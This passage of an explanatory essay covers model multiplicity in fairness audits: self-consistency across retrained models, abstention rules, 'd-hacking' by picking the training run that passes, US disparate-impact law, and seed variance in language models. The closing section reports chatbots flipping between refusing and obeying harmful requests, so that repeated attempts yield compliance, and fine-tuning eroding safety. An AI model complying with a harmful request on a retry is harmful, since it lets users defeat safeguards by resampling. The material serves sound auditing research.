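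Averaging several models reduces that dependence. When Summers and Dinneen combined the predictions of five networks, two such combinations disagreed on 4.1% of pictures, compared with 10.7% for two single networks. Combining 20 networks lowered disagreement to 2.0% but required 20 times as much training. Averaging five versions of the network saved during a single run lowered it to 6.1% with no extra training.

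## What an audit should examine

An auditor checking whether a lender treats applicants fairly can test the model the lender uses. The auditor can also ask the lender to repeat the training, and then compare the resulting models.

An audit should start with the deployed model, because that model determines who gets a loan. If it rejects too many creditworthy women, it harms them even if nine other training runs would have produced a fairer model. Testing it also takes few resources, and because it always produces the same output for the same application, someone else can check the results later.

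But an auditor needs more than one model to find out whether another run would have accepted Ann, or how fair the next model is likely to be when the lender retrains in a year.

### Measuring agreement between models

De Sa and Cooper returned to the problem in 2024 with seven other researchers. Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define the self-consistency of a training process, for a given person, as the probability that two models from that process agree about the person. To estimate it, an auditor trains *B* models and counts how many say no (*B*₀) and how many say yes (*B*₁):

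self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

The fraction is the share of all pairs of models that disagree. If 100 models split evenly over Ann, her self-consistency is

1 − (2 × 50 × 50) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.49

If 90 reject her and 10 accept her, it is

1 − (2 × 90 × 10) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.82

The score is lowest when the models split evenly, and this minimum gets closer to 0.5 as the number of models grows. Full agreement gives 1. The formula ignores whether the predictions are correct, so a process whose models all make the same mistake about Ann also scores 1. Ignoring correctness has one advantage, because researchers check predictions against recorded outcomes, and those outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

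The study's best-known result concerns COMPAS, a dataset that researchers use to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained 101 random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, each on a different resample of the training data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split more evenly than about 82 to 18 on their predictions. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so their predictions were little better than coin flips. A conventional fairness audit would have found almost nothing wrong, because average error rates for white and non-white defendants differed by only 1 percentage point and false positive rates by 2 points.

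These models differed because their training data differed. The researchers had planned to study other sources of variation, such as the order of the examples, but changed direction after their first results. The COMPAS figure therefore supports the distributional view but not the 2022 paper's claims about hardware and software. It may also overstate how much a new random seed would matter, because a standard resample draws from the original records with replacement and leaves out about 37% of them, which disturbs training more than reshuffling does.

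Self-consistency also counts only final answers. If half the models put a defendant's risk at 49% and the other half at 51%, their estimates are nearly the same, but a cutoff at 50% produces an even split. That split comes more from the cutoff than from the training.

George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, explain why models trained on other data matter even when a lender has only one set of records and training is fully deterministic. A past borrower with an 80% chance of repaying either repaid or defaulted, and the lender's records show only which happened. If a few borderline borrowers had turned out differently, the same procedure would have produced another model. To estimate the effect, George and colleagues fit a model, use its predicted probabilities to generate new outcomes for the same borrowers, retrain, and measure how far each person's prediction moves.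 They acknowledge that the estimate can be biased because it relies on the model being examined.

### Declining to decide

Cooper and colleagues also built a system that gives no answer when its models disagree too much. It trains many models on resampled data, has each one vote on a person, and computes the self-consistency of the votes. If that reaches a minimum set in advance, the system returns the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains, and the decision passes to another procedure, such as human review. With 101 models and a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 have to agree, whereas an ordinary majority vote needs only 51.

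On COMPAS, this rule would leave almost half of the people without a prediction. Developers can reduce that number by making each voter a combination of several models, which makes the votes more consistent. On Old Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, the basic version abstained for 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. The version with combined models abstained for 5.4% and 2.0%.

Accuracy improved too, though mostly because the system abstained on the hard cases. A single random forest misclassified about 17% of people in the census data. The basic version misclassified about 8% of the people it decided on, and the layered version about 14%. Among the people the basic version abstained on, the error rate was close to 40%. Someone still has to decide those cases, and a human reviewer may be no more consistent than the models.

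The researchers were surprised to find that once they accounted for disagreement between models, almost every benchmark they tried was close to fair, meaning that error rates barely differed between groups. They had not used any technique for reducing bias. Old Adult was one of only two exceptions. Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups, but these differences mostly cancelled out over many models. Some of the unfairness others have reported on these benchmarks may therefore come from judging only a few models.

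The researchers also used 2017 mortgage records from New York (244,107 examples) and Texas (576,978 examples), because small datasets could have explained the result. The New York models missed positive cases more often for Hispanic applicants than for others, but by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, even before any abstention.

The finding is more useful to researchers than to applicants because the 0.7-point gap is an average over thousands of models, and Cooper and colleagues note that no individual model necessarily has that gap. A lender whose process is fair on average can still deploy an unfair model, so auditing the process can't replace testing the deployed model. Equal error rates also don't guarantee equal approval rates, which are the usual comparison in American discrimination law.

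Computing time is a weak objection to auditing the training process for models of this kind. The researchers trained several million of them in roughly ten hours of computing.

### Picking the run that passes

Developers who train many models also have to choose one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers usually pick the most accurate, although other models may be just as accurate and treat groups or individuals differently. When that happens, a developer can pick the model with the smallest gap between groups without losing accuracy, but one who wants to discriminate can also pick a model that does so and defend the choice on grounds of accuracy.

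The same freedom makes a rejection like Ann's harder to justify. The three researchers recommend that developers specify what a model must achieve besides accuracy, and document how they chose. They object less to chance itself. They call a choice arbitrary if nobody thought about it, and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. By their definition, a lender that keeps its first model without considering others has chosen arbitrarily.

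An auditor needs to know how many models the developer trained. Suppose that each run has a 50% chance of producing a model that passes a fairness test, and that the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of five runs passes is

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 97%

If half of the models a training process produces fail a fairness test, a developer who trains five will almost always have one that passes and can submit only that one. An auditor who doesn't know about the others may conclude that the process reliably produces fair models.

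Applicants may still benefit from the choice if the chosen model really is fairer than the rest. If it passed because of luck in which test cases were used, its advantage will disappear with new applicants, as most of the accuracy differences in Jordan's experiment did. The auditor can check by testing the model on data the developer has never seen. The number of earlier runs doesn't bias this test, but the count matters again if the developer can retrain and resubmit after each failure, because one of the attempts will eventually pass by luck.

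Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, show how misleading a favourable result can be. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using a method meant to equalise approval rates for men and women, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice as large as any of the others. On its best division, the gap was 6.7 points and it looked like the fairest of the four. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression's average gap was 9.2 points and its smallest was 0.8. Each new division changed both the training data and the test cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller gap came from a fairer model or a lucky choice of test cases.

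The name "d-hacking" alludes to "p-hacking", the practice of analysing data in different ways until something looks statistically significant. The remedies are similar, and Black, Gillis and Hall want developers to document every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. Developers should also register the details of each test, because Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found that evaluating the same model in different ways can produce widely different fairness scores.

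The record should include data preparation too. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) predicted people's income from data with missing values. The share of people who could get conflicting predictions from equally good models ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how the researchers filled the gaps. The record would also show what the developer knew about the range of possible outcomes, which matters for negligence on Hilbert's account of responsibility.

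### What American law asks for

American law does not set a general fairness score that every model must reach. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Popular fairness toolkits implement the rule. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this erases important legal distinctions. A court would not automatically reach different verdicts on the two fixed-seed models from Qian's study that fell just above and just below the 80% threshold.

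A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate, but showing a disparity is only the first step. The firm can answer that its practice serves a business need. It may still lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served that need equally well. Retraining could produce such an alternative if it yields an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) proposes making firms show that they conducted a reasonable search for such alternatives before deploying a model.

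It is unclear how much searching would be reasonable. In 2020 the federal housing department stressed that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it wrote that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025; last revised May 2026) concludes that neither the case law nor the regulators' guidance gives a consistent or precise answer.

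They propose a stopping rule. The firm decides in advance what another training run costs and how much a smaller disparity is worth. If a run costs $100 and the firm values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it should stop once it can expect another run to reduce the gap by no more than

$100 / $10,000 per point = 0.01 points

The firm can't observe this expected gain directly, so after each run an algorithm computes an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The firm can then show a court that further retraining was unlikely to help. In experiments on credit and housing datasets, the true gain from another run had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The algorithm stopped much closer to the ideal point in some cases than in others.

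A firm that follows this procedure trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, as in d-hacking. A good-faith search differs from d-hacking in that the firm discloses the search and the improvement holds for new applicants. Hays and colleagues allow for the second difference by distinguishing a model's measured gap from its true one.

Federal enforcement is moving away from such comparisons. By October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, and had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The administration also wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil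 rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into federal employment law in 1991.

No federal rule appears to require evidence from repeated training runs. Black, Gillis and Hall reviewed American AI policy in 2024 and found that it called for fairness testing but did little to ensure that the results were robust. They point out that courts already expect plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than random variation, and argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should meet a comparable standard. Reporting results from several training runs would be an obvious way to do so.

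### Language models

Developers can rarely afford to train a large language model many times. Even fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is expensive enough that comparisons across several random seeds are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025).

A single chatbot's answers also vary because it chooses words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests at an average flip rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1 and 7.8% at zero, where rounding differences may explain some of the remaining flips. When a model obeyed a request at least once, a user would need a median of two attempts to get it to obey. An auditor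 can measure this variation by asking the deployed model each question many times, without retraining it.

An auditor who queries one model repeatedly is still testing only one training run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models from several runs. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers fine-tuned five copies that differed only in their seed, then scored how readily each copy went along with harmful requests. They ran one set of tests at a temperature of zero to limit the effect of random word choice. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so a single run would have shown the direction of the change but would not have reliably shown its size.

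Ordinary margins of error do not cover this variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six fine-tuning runs of a speech model, again with only the seed changed. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the margin of error from a single run would suggest. That margin accounts for chance in the selection of test recordings but not in training, so an auditor who reports it for one model will be too confident about the training process.

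Some behaviours are much more stable across training runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training method. The researchers estimated they would need about 11 seeds per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

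Evidence on training from scratch comes mostly from smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Most developed similarly, with a few outliers. For a model with 3 billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds, but the measured effect of the new training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Fairness also differed significantly among 25 BERT models, each trained from scratch with its own seed, in an experiment cited by Ganesh and colleagues (2023).

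An auditor of a large model will usually have to accept that it comes from a single pre-training run. Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat, so a company that adapts someone else's model for hiring or lending could reasonably do it several times. But repeating it also lets a developer choose the run that passes. If a developer fine-tunes ten versions and releases the one with the best safety score, the auditor needs to know about the other nine, just as with a lender that chooses among five credit models.
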